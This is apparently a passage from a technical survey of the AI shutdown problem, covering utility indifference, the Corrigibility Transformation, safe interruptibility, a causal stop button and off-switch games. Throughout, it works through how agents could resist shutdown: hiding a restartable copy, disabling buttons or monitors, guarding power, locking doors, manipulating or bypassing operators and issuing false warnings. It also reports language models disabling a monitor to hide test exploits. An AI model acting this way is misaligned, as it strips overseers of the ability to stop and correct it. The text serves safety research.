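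Causal indifference avoids the mismatch because it has no correction, but without one, nothing cancels the agent's preference for a pause. Raising the chance of a pause from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the second term of the agent's objective from 3 to 5.4, so the agent would give up as much as 2.4 of its normal performance to do this. It has a reason to influence how people shut it down, though not whether they do. The R_S that Carey and Everitt use in their proofs avoids this because it penalises only failure to shut down, and so scores a pause and a deletion alike. They acknowledge that the concept of shutdown has received little attention.

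### One correction per version

The obvious fix is to give each version of shutdown its own correction, 4 for a pause and 10 for a deletion. Every outcome is then worth 10, so the agent gains nothing by changing the odds before or after the button press.

This requires a complete list of the versions of shutdown. Suppose the list has only two entries and the agent hides a copy of itself that someone will later restart. The operators delete the original and record a deletion, which adds a correction of 10. If the surviving copy makes the outcome as good as a pause, which is worth 6, the total is 16, and the agent has a strong reason to seek deletion. An agent designed before June 2026 might also have lacked an entry for a withdrawal like that of Fable 5.

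Compensation also requires some way to tell which version of shutdown occurred. An hour after the press, a paused agent and a deleted one may look the same to anyone without access to the storage. Operators may also pause an agent in March and delete it in May. If they wrongly record one pause in five as a deletion, a pause is worth 6 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 11.2, instead of 10, and the agent has a reason to cause presses that end in a pause.

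The biggest drawback of the repair is that it removes preferences the designers want the agent to have. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post on an AI alignment forum, explains that if an agent with ordinary complete preferences prefers one outcome with the button unpressed to another, it can't be indifferent between each of those two and a single outcome with the button pressed. By the same reasoning, an agent that is indifferent between no press and a pause, and between no press and a deletion, must also be indifferent between a pause and a deletion.

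That may be what we want when the operators choose the version, but not when the agent does. If "finishes the batch and stops" and "stops in the middle" each had their own correction, the agent would have no reason to finish the batch. If "ignores the order" had one too, the agent would have no reason to obey. Designers would therefore have to separate the differences the operators control from those the agent controls, and some are controlled by both. For example, whether a restart is possible depends on what the operators keep and on the state in which the agent leaves its memory.

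### The averaging objection

An expected-utility agent doesn't need to know which version of shutdown will follow a press, because it can multiply the value of each version by its probability and add up the results. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* argues that the 2015 results are straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility and don't rely on any unique feature of the shutdown problem. By the same reasoning, one could say that a press equally likely to cause a pause or a deletion is worth 3 and is fully defined. VanderWeele's definition seems to support this, since it requires only that a description entail one probability distribution over outcomes.

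The objection is correct when the odds are fixed, as they are if the operators follow a set policy that the agent can't influence. A single correction of 7 then works, and there is no need to list the versions. The average is the same kind of quantity as the overall effect of surgery under a hospital's current referral pattern.

But if the agent can change the odds, the average value of a press depends on what the agent does. It is 3 if the agent says nothing to the operators and 5.4 if the agent persuades them, so "someone presses the button" doesn't determine one distribution until we specify the agent's action. A designer therefore can't write a single constant into the utility function in advance. Soares and colleagues' correction already allows for this, because f is a function of the agent's action. They note that if the agent acted many times, f would need separate terms for every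 partial history.

If the correction were still recomputed after the press, to remove the remaining preference for a pause, the agent would no longer have a reason to shut down. A correction that adjusted to the agent's second action would cancel whatever the agent gained by shutting down. The correction must therefore stop adjusting at some point, and the agent keeps its preferences about anything that people decide later. Averaging gives the agent a definite value for a press at every moment, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to the kind of shutdown it gets.

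### Signs of a coming press

Indifferent agents also respond poorly to evidence that someone is about to press the button. Suppose the agent can start a long batch of records, worth 10 if nobody presses the button and −20 if someone does, or a short batch, worth 6 either way. An ordinary agent weighing both outcomes would choose the long batch only if the chance of a press were below about 13 per cent.

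Soares and colleagues' agent chooses the long batch even if it can see an operator reaching for the button, because it considers only the case where nobody presses it. A causally indifferent agent gives both cases equal weight whatever it has seen. The long batch scores 10 − 20 = −10 and the short one 6 + 6 = 12, so it chooses the short batch even if the chance of a press is one in a million. Both agents ignore the operator's approach, though it might be good evidence that the agent's goal is mistaken, and we might want the agent to start winding down its work before the operator presses the button.

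These agents ignore the evidence for the same reason that they leave the button alone. The designers make an agent indifferent to its influence on the press by cutting the press off from its causes in the agent's calculations, and those causes include everything that could warn of it. Arbital reports a suspicion that an agent reasoning with the do-operator might misbehave because it gives the actual world a very low probability. The agent would be trying to make sense of a world where, for example, the operator's finger is on the button but the button stays up.

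*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a post that develops an idea of Chris Olah's, gives an example with a strange result. An agent can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (which leads someone to press the button), or destroy the button and make 9. It must choose an action that would still be best if the state of the button were held fixed. No single action meets this condition. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so it should have made paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, so it should have shut down. The only solution is to choose at random between these two actions. The agent then never destroys the button, but it shuts down only when nobody has pressed the button.

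### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach, in which the agent never has to put a value on being shut down. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal and adds a choice to every action: the agent may refuse any update that arrives while it is acting, at no cost, or accept it. The reward for taking action a in state s is

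Q(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(s, a₀) if it refuses them.

Here Q(s, a₀) is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, since Q already includes expected future reward.

The agent gains nothing by giving up utility to block a shutdown signal, because the calculation already assumes that it can refuse without losing any. Accepting adds the bonus, so the agent accepts. In the pause-and-deletion example, carrying on with the work and accepting any order is worth 10 + δ, while giving up 1 to make a pause more likely is worth 9 + δ. The calculation doesn't use the 6 or the 0, so the agent has no average to manipulate, and the problem does not recur for orders that arrive in the expected way.

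Hudson represents an order as a single bit, which is 1 if someone has sent a signal through a "designated channel". In a small simulated grid, the agent must cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile has a 90 per cent chance of shutting the agent down unless the agent first presses a button to disable that tile. Only one tile represents a designated channel, and Hudson wants the agent to leave that one enabled and disable the other.

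In the two settings where the designated tile was active, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile sent a signal. None of the four alternative designs reached 10 per cent. Agents that could not refuse mostly disabled the tile in advance. In a second experiment, agents picked fruit. Those that received a large fixed reward for accepting updates often passed over good fruit to get themselves updated, as one would expect from Soares and colleagues' theorem about excessive rewards.

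Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that they would be shut down if a monitor noticed the exploit. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but the rate fell to 1 per cent when the prompt described the transformed goal. The grid and the coding tasks each had only one form of shutdown, so the results don't show how the agents would behave if they could influence which form it took.

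The transformation moves the ambiguity from what counts as being off to what counts as pressing the off-switch. An operator who sends the signal and one who cuts the power may both say they pressed it, but only the first has used a designated channel. The agent has a reason to prevent the power cut. It also has a reason to prefer a cut that leads to a pause over one that leads to deletion, because its original goal ranks a pause higher.

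The two kinds of press may also be connected. Q(s, a₀) depends on what would happen if the agent refused an order, and operators would probably respond to a refusal by cutting the power. If the agent's predictions include this response, guarding the power supply makes refusal more valuable, and the transformed goal rewards the agent for guarding it even though the agent intends to accept the order. Hudson rules this out by assuming that the agent loses nothing by refusing, but that might not hold for a system that people can unplug. Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and recommends building the channel so that disrupting it always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

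## Interruptions imposed at random: safe interruptibility and the causal stop button

Compensating an agent for a shutdown requires calculating how much it loses by being shut down. Some designers avoid that calculation by making the interruption independent of its usual causes, as a drug trial does when it assigns patients to treatment at random rather than by how ill they are. Researchers have applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error and to agents that can reason about why people press buttons.

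### A robot that learns to stay indoors

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes now earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which its owners didn't intend. Deleting the interrupted trips from its training data may not help, because that is likely to introduce another bias.

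Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption happen inside the agent. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, given what has happened so far. During an interruption, a fixed interruption policy temporarily replaces the agent's own, telling it for example to stop moving or to step back from a cliff. Let π be the agent's own policy and π_INT the replacement, and let I(h) be 1 if the history h calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then takes action a with probability

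θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h).

Here θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect once someone presses the button. The scheme therefore randomises only compliance with the press. Operators can still press the button for any reason, including that the robot is about to fall off a cliff.

The button is designed to fail sometimes because, if every interruption took effect, the robot would never learn what carrying boxes in the rain earns. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when doctors give a drug to every severely ill patient, which leaves no untreated patients to compare them with. Orseau and Armstrong require θ to rise towards 1 as the agent learns. Their proofs allow, for example, θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is at most 1. If c is 1, about 7 per cent of interruptions still fail after a million steps and 5 per cent after a billion. A smaller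 c makes failures rarer but slows the agent's exploration. The agent makes a new random draw at each step, so an operator who holds the button down will rarely have to wait long.

### What safe interruptibility requires

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. To make this precise, take the history h that the interrupted agent has actually produced by time t, and imagine that all interruptions stop there. Let V(π, h) be the reward the agent would then expect from following its own policy, with later rewards counting for less, and V(π*, h) the reward it would expect from the best possible policy. Safe interruptibility requires that

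V(π*, h) − V(π, h) → 0 as t grows,

whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the interruption policy is, for some schedule on which θ approaches 1. (A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.) An agent that people keep interrupting never gets to live out either future, so the definition compares potential outcomes.

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives can fail this test. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or move on and earn 1 at every step, except that interruptions in the new place force it into an action that earns nothing. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. Staying is therefore worth 1.8, while moving on is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if at least half of them take effect. The agent stays because it has learned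 to avoid interruption.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard learning algorithms that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), for the value of taking each action a in each state s. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Both algorithms then move the estimate for that action towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over all actions a′,

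Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

The discount γ sets how much a reward one step later is worth. Q-learning uses the best action available to the agent in the new state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there, even if an operator forced it.

To see the difference, simplify the warehouse so that the day ends after one box, and let γ be 0.9.

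| | Value of sorting indoors | Value of going outside |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Sarsa, interrupted on half the days | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

The Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in. Q-learning gives a rainy day its full value because the robot has occasionally carried a box in the rain when the interruption failed. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and can get from any state to any other. Standard Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so if its table updates draw a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action.

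Sarsa correctly estimates how well the robot will do under the interruptions it actually gets, and Q-learning correctly estimates how well it would do without them. These are the effects of different interventions. Safety here requires Q-learning's estimate, even though it is less realistic because the robot does get interrupted.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to the fact that Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't quite right, since one variant of Sarsa learns only about its own policy and still ignores interruptions. Whether Sarsa ignores them depends on whether it updates its estimates with the action the agent chose or the one it carried out. Langlois and Everitt also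 extended the result for Q-learning to anything that changes an agent's actions after it chooses them and before it carries them out. The drawback is that an agent that ignores every such change won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

Other training methods give no such protection. Evolution strategies, which favour the policies that earn the most reward, can produce agents that hide from their supervisor or disable the off-switch. Leike and colleagues also class policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for reinforcement learning on language models, as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

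### What the scheme holds fixed

The proofs assume that an interruption affects the world only through the action the agent performs. If an operator makes the robot roll indoors, the result must be the same as if the robot had chosen to. This is Rubin's requirement that an outcome not depend on the mechanism that assigns the treatment.

Leike and colleagues built a small simulated warehouse that breaks this assumption. The agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. Half the time, a tile on the direct route holds the agent in place until the run ends, for a score of −100. An agent that always takes this route averages less than −25. The agent can instead detour to a button that disables the tile. If the whole trip then takes 15 steps, for example, it scores 35. The tile changes what every action does rather than replacing one action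 with another, so even Q-learning would correctly learn that trying to move off the tile often fails, and would press the button.

Many real shutdowns are more like the tile. Cutting power to a whole rack also stops the database, so the agent's usual actions have different results afterwards. Hudson objects that the scheme works only if the agent's state space leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signal. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to groups of agents, where interrupting one changes what the others learn. For instance, if operators often halt one robot in a narrow corridor, the robots queuing behind it may learn to avoid the corridor even though nobody has interrupted them.

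The scheme also gives each agent a single interruption policy, which the theorem allows to be any policy made up of things the agent does. The policy can depend on the situation, such as "finish the payment, then stop", but it can't represent deletion, after which the agent does nothing and learns nothing. Deletion also violates the condition that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the result for Q-learning applies only to pauses.

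*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility more broadly, as people's ability to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point. It recommends graded measures, from slowing the agent down to isolating it and finally terminating it, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. Pausing and redirecting fit Orseau and Armstrong's scheme well, but terminating the agent doesn't, nor does reversing a payment if the bank has to do it.

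Like Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent, a safely interruptible agent doesn't prepare for interruptions, even one that comes at 2 am every night. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, which they say may need "a completely different solution".

### The causal stop button

Q-learning takes no account of why an interruption happened. A more capable agent would probably have a model of the people who press the button, and could work out how to influence them. *Stop button*, a post that a pseudonymous author called tailcalled published on the forum LessWrong in 2021, proposes a goal for such an agent:

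U = B_s + V_f.

B measures whether someone presses the button and the AI shuts down, say within a minute. V is the goal the designers originally gave the AI. The subscripts indicate counterfactuals. B_s is the value B would have if a human tried to press the button, and V_f is the value V would have if no human tried. The AI should therefore shut down if people want it to and pursue V if they don't.

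This resembles the causal indifference that Carey and Everitt analyse, but it intervenes one step earlier, on people's wish to press the button rather than on the instruction. As with causal indifference, the agent has a reason to keep the button working. It has no reason to press the button itself, because pressing it would lower V_f.

To train such an agent, developers would need a simulation with separate models of the physical world and of people's behaviour, so that they could change what people want and nothing else. In effect, they toss a fair coin for each simulated run to decide whether people will try to stop the agent at some point, whatever it does. They adjust the agent to increase B in runs where people try to stop it, and V in runs where they don't. Frightening or reassuring people can't change how the coin lands, so training never rewards the agent for doing either. The post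 describes the result as an agent that has a fixed 50 per cent uncertainty about whether it should stop and treats people's behaviour as evidence of the answer.

The post lists several problems with its own proposal. The agent might monitor people obsessively for signs that they want to press the button. It would have a reason to keep them alive, because only living people can try to press the button, but no reason to keep them happy. It would also have no reason to connect its other projects to the button. In one scenario, the AI shuts down on request and its drones go on to kill everyone, yet both B_s and V_f are high. Any version of shutdown counts as a success under B as long as this one AI is off.

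### Wishes that have reasons

In training, only the coin causes a wish to stop the agent, but in real life people usually want to stop an AI because of something it has done. A commenter with the username So8res based an objection on this difference. Suppose the AI sets up machinery to kill everyone, because V happens to require it, and the humans run for the button. The AI locks the doors because it has learned to care about wishes that come from outside the normal course of events, and this wish obviously came from people seeing the machinery.

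One of tailcalled's replies is that if people are already trying to press the button, setting them to try changes nothing. This is the consistency condition, and Pearl's proof of it applies. It shows that U gives the right score to what happens on Tuesday, provided that "people want to press the button" is a single variable in the model. But the proof doesn't cover what the trained agent will do, because training has included only imposed wishes. The agent will treat reasoned wishes the same way only if the difference between the two doesn't affect its behaviour, a condition called version irrelevance that no theorem guarantees.

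The other reply is stronger. A trained agent can't detect counterfactuals directly, so it must tell imposed wishes from reasoned ones by what it observes. If it tends to build a fortress, for example, then in some simulated runs it will build one and the coin will make people want to stop it soon afterwards. That looks just like a reaction to the fortress, and training penalises the agent for locking the door. The agent would therefore have practised on many wishes that appear to have reasons.

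But such coincidences rarely happen several times in a row. A month later, in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled accepted that this is a serious problem for anything more complicated than a stop button. The example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training run, people spontaneously say that they want a particular dish, and the AI earns its reward by getting it for them. In real life, they object just after the AI suggests something they find unethical. After enough objections, the AI can infer that people are reacting to its suggestions. Their objections are then no longer evidence of the hidden preference it learned to serve, so it has no reason to respect them.

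Suppose, for example, an imposed objection has a 1 in 10 chance of coming right after something the AI did. Five in a row would all do so by chance once in 100,000 times. An AI that began to ignore people after the fifth would lose almost nothing in training, so training would hardly discourage it, even though the AI might hear five such objections in an afternoon in real life.

According to the follow-up post, the stop button itself is safe because the AI shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, before it has seen much evidence that people react to what it does. This is plausible if the shutdown is final, but less convincing if operators pause the agent, fix something and restart it with its memory intact. After five pauses, each just after a mistake, the agent has the same evidence as the AI that orders food. The argument also assumes that the agent hasn't already learned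 from other dealings with people that they usually have reasons for what they want. So8res thought that a capable agent would notice the exception in its training and work out what was going on.

### A trial whose patients know about the coin

The situation is like a trial whose patients know how they were chosen for treatment. Suppose investigators assign people to an exercise programme by lottery, everyone knows this, and half of those assigned keep it up. Outside the trial, doctors prescribe the programme to patients with worrying test results, and 80 per cent of them keep it up. The lottery makes the two groups in the trial comparable, so the trial correctly measures the effect of a programme that people know they were given by chance. It can't measure the effect of a programme that a doctor prescribed for a reason, and a larger trial would only measure the first effect more precisely.

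Similarly, a developer might find that an agent obeys 99 per cent of imposed wishes to stop it. Millions more simulated runs could make that figure more exact without showing how often the agent obeys people who have seen it do something alarming. Those are the people whose wishes matter most, and their reasons are also the easiest to recognise. (Leike and colleagues' safety score for their simulated warehouse has a related weakness. It counts only the runs without an interruption, and they warn that it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.)

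In a drug trial, investigators can often hide who received the drug by giving the control group a placebo. The equivalent here would be to give the simulated people convincing reasons for wanting to stop the agent. Random reasons are easy to add, but a capable agent could check whether they fit what it had done. Reasons that fit would have to depend on the agent's behavior, which would let it influence whether people want to stop it. The coin was supposed to prevent that influence. For this reason, tailcalled rejects any partial version of the intervention that leaves the agent some control.

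The follow-up post considers one way around this. Developers would predict how people would react to the agent's current policy, then alter those reactions just enough that people do or don't try to stop it. While improving the policy, they would ignore its influence on the reactions. The simulated wishes would be more realistic, and training still wouldn't reward manipulation. But each improvement changes the reactions that the next one depends on, so a step might make the agent worse, and the process might cycle without settling on a policy.

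## The off-switch game: deferring to a human who can press the button

People often press an off-switch because they have noticed a problem. An agent that ignores why they pressed it misses this information, whereas a robot trying to help them would treat the press as a reason to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small game between a human and a robot.

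### Why the robot waits

The robot is considering one action, such as a large update to a company's records. The action is worth U to the human, who knows this value but can't write down all her preferences for the robot in advance. The robot has only a probability for each possible value of U, and its goal is to maximize the human's utility. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

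| Robot's move | Result if the human would switch it off | Result if the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | 0 | U |

A rational human presses the button exactly when U is below 0. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is the better of the two results in every case. Acting at once gives up the chance to avoid a bad action, and switching off gives up the chance of a good one. In symbols,

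E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is what the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the best it can expect from deciding alone. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is 99 per cent sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off.

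For example, suppose the update is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2. Acting at once yields 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the update if it is worth +4 and stops it if it is worth −2, for an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

Deferring makes sense for the robot only if being switched off depends on the human's reasons. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whether or not the update was good, waiting would yield only half of 1, or 0.5, on average. The robot would therefore protect itself from lightning, though it would still let the human switch it off. In tailcalled's training scheme, a coin flip imposes the wish to stop the agent, so that wish, like the lightning, doesn't depend on the human's reasons.

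### Humans who make mistakes

Real people fall somewhere between the rational human and the lightning. If the human chooses wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whatever the kind of update, waiting yields 2 − 3e. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car, which shouldn't offer an off-switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

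They also derive a general formula. Let the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The slope measures how closely the human's choices follow the value of the action. It is zero for lightning, which leaves only the loss from being overridden. The variance is zero for a robot that is certain of U, and such a robot will wait only for a human who never errs.

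Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain asks about everything and is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the robot estimates the human's preferences from a signal she sends. The robot never disables the switch when she is fully rational, but when she is less rational, it must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, and uncertainty may not be enough.

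*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The second reason is a particular problem when the human and the robot have different off-states in mind.

### Clean and abrupt stops

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign being off a utility of 0 "without loss of generality". This is harmless if being off has one value, because adding the same number to every utility changes no decision. It is also harmless if different people value being off differently, since we can measure U relative to the value each person places on it. But if one press can lead to either of two outcomes, one better than the other, they can't both have a utility of 0.

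Suppose a stop is clean with probability p and leaves the records as they were, for a value of 0. Otherwise it is abrupt and locks the staff out of the database for a day, for a value of −3. The robot can always switch itself off cleanly, and the human believes that her button is just as safe. She presses it whenever the update is worth −2, so waiting yields

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (1 − p) × (−3) = 2 − 1.5(1 − p).

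Waiting yields more than the 1 from acting at once only if p is greater than 1/3. If every stop is abrupt, waiting yields 0.5, and a robot that wants only to help the human will bypass her. The human is perfectly rational given her beliefs, but she is mistaken about what her button does.

The human does better if she knows the odds. When an update is bad, she compares the −2 from letting it through with the expected −3(1 − p) from pressing, and presses only if p is above 1/3. Below that, she lets the bad update through, and the robot gets the same 1 from waiting as from acting. The threshold is the same as before because she lets good updates through in any case, so she and the robot are both comparing a bad update with an average stop. She does better still if she can see which kind of stop is coming, since she can then press only when it will be clean.

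| Chance of a clean stop | Waiting, if she thinks all stops are clean | Waiting, if she knows the odds | Waiting, if she knows which kind is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Acting at once yields 1 in every row. Knowing the odds therefore removes the robot's reason to bypass the human, but doesn't always give the robot a reason to wait. When p is below 1/3, the human would never press the button, even though it works.

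The relevant p is the chance of a clean stop given that someone presses the button during a bad update. The company that stops its agents cleanly nine times in ten for maintenance does so only one time in five in an emergency. If the robot learned p from the maintenance log, it would expect 1.85 from waiting and would defer. The expected value of waiting in an emergency is actually 0.8, so a robot that knew the emergency rate would bypass the human.

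The game does have an advantage over utility indifference here. The robot shares the human's interest in a clean stop, so it has a reason to prepare for one. If saving its work first would raise p from 0.5 to 1, the robot would give up as much as 0.75 to save it, whereas Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent would give up nothing.

### What a press reveals

In the original game, the robot can infer from a press that U is below 0. When stops can go wrong, it can infer only that the human prefers the stop she expects to the action. Suppose an action is worth −1 and half of all stops are abrupt. A human who knows this expects −1.5 from pressing the button, so she lets the action go ahead even though she dislikes it. If the robot assumes that being off is worth 0, it will wrongly conclude that she approved of the action and may be more willing to repeat it.

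The same problem arises if the human and the robot disagree about how long "off" lasts. The original game ends after one move, so cancelling an action and deleting the robot have the same effect in it. Suppose the robot would otherwise have ten more chances like the first, each worth 2 on average if it waits. A human who thinks the button only cancels the current action will press it to avoid losing 2, but one who thinks it deletes the robot will accept that loss to keep the 20 still to come. If she doesn't press the button, the robot can't tell from that alone whether she liked the action or wanted to keep the robot.

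### Request, obedience and shutdown

Carey and Everitt separate several steps that the off-switch game combines. In their model, the agent makes a first decision D₁, the human either requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision D₂ about whether to obey. The outcome S is 0 if the agent and any subagents have shut down. The human's utility U comes last.

One example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It can manipulate a user into staying, and if the user still asks it to stop, it can open a new chat window and continue. The model also covers cases where an agent is willing to stop but has already created subagents that won't, and cases where a human unplugs the agent, so its willingness doesn't matter.

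Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

- Obedience, as before: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, E[U] is less than E[U_{S=0}].
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

U_{S=0} is the utility the human would have if S were set to 0. Zero is now a neutral level of utility, below which the human is worse off than she should be, and switching the agent off may leave her above or below it. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant human wouldn't ask to switch it off if doing so would be a disaster.

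An agent can also shut down at the right times without obeying instructions. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says, which happens to be right. They call such an agent shutdown aligned. It fails a user who simply wants it to obey, and it judges for itself whether being off would be better, so it also chooses which kind of "off" to compare with staying on.

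A shutdown instructable agent provably benefits the human, in the sense that E[U] is at least 0. Where shutting down would be better than continuing, the vigilant human requests it and the obedient agent complies, so the human gets the shutdown utility, U_{S=0}. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent had always shut down, and caution means that the expected utility of always shutting down is at least 0.

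### What the guarantee needs

The proof uses U_{S=0} as the value the human should compare with continuing, the value when the agent obeys, and the average value if the agent always shut down. All three must refer to the same kind of shutdown. To see what can go wrong, suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −2, the human can see which, and the agent always obeys. Every shutdown is either clean, worth 0, or abrupt, worth −3.

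| Stops the human expects | Actual stops | She stops the bad action | Condition that fails | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Yes | None | 0.5 |
| Clean | Abrupt | Yes | Caution | −1 |
| Abrupt | Clean | No | Vigilance | −0.5 |
| Abrupt | Abrupt | No | Caution | −0.5 |

Expecting clean stops doesn't make the human less vigilant, because Carey and Everitt allow a vigilant human to request shutdown more often than necessary. Caution fails, but a developer who had tested only clean stops wouldn't know this and would conclude that the agent was beneficial. In fact, the human would lose 1 on average, twice as much as if she had no button. If she expects abrupt stops, the agent is obedient and safe to switch off, but she isn't vigilant, because she leaves it running when she should stop it.

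These failures don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when all three conditions hold for the shutdowns that actually occur. To use it, someone has to specify the kind of shutdown, or mix of kinds, that each situation would lead to. This includes situations where nobody asks the agent to stop, because caution averages over those too.

Under two stricter conditions, the guarantee would hold for any kind of stop, without knowing the mix. The first is that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than the best kind of stop. The second is that always shutting down would be at least neutral on average, even if every stop were the worst kind. But few useful agents would meet these conditions. Carey and Everitt mention a system in charge of an electricity network, where switching off directly could be dangerous. Such a system might be cautious if shutdown means handing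 control to human operators first, but not if it means cutting the power to its servers. They think shutdown should ideally include returning control to the user responsibly, which would limit the guarantee to a small class of stops.

### When the human and the robot know different things

A robot halfway through a transaction may know that a stop would be abrupt even if the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study games where each player sees something the other doesn't. They find that the robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

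In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has code to delete some files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the human's operating system, and only the human knows which version is running.

| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code at once and waits only with the newer code. Mistakes with the older code lose little, and when the assistant waits, the human knows that it has the newer code.

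Garber and colleagues let the value of being off vary with the state of the world, so their framework covers both clean and abrupt stops, although the value is 0 in their examples. In the earlier example of the update worth +4 or −2, with even odds of a clean stop, suppose only the robot can tell which kind of stop is coming. It averages 1.25 if it always waits, and 1.5 if it waits when a stop would be clean and acts at once when it would be abrupt. Knowing more than the human about the stop is enough to give the robot a reason to bypass the human.

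It could also tell her when a stop would be abrupt. She would then decline to press the button in those cases, and always waiting would yield 1.5 too. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot can communicate everything it observes, it can always defer without loss. But partial communication can make it defer less, and so can giving the human more information. In a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if she sees the whole number.

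The human also has to believe what the robot tells her. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that detects a failing shelf bracket. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that something is wrong. Fetching the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot fetches the item without asking and will probably bring down the stack. If they had agreed that a question means danger, the robot would have asked and she would have stopped it.

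Tong's robot has private information about the action rather than the stop, but the human would have to trust a warning about the stop in the same way. In these games the human can trust the robot because they share a goal. In practice, an agent with other goals could avoid shutdown by warning that every stop would be abrupt, and an operator who couldn't check the warnings would have to choose between ignoring true ones and obeying false ones.

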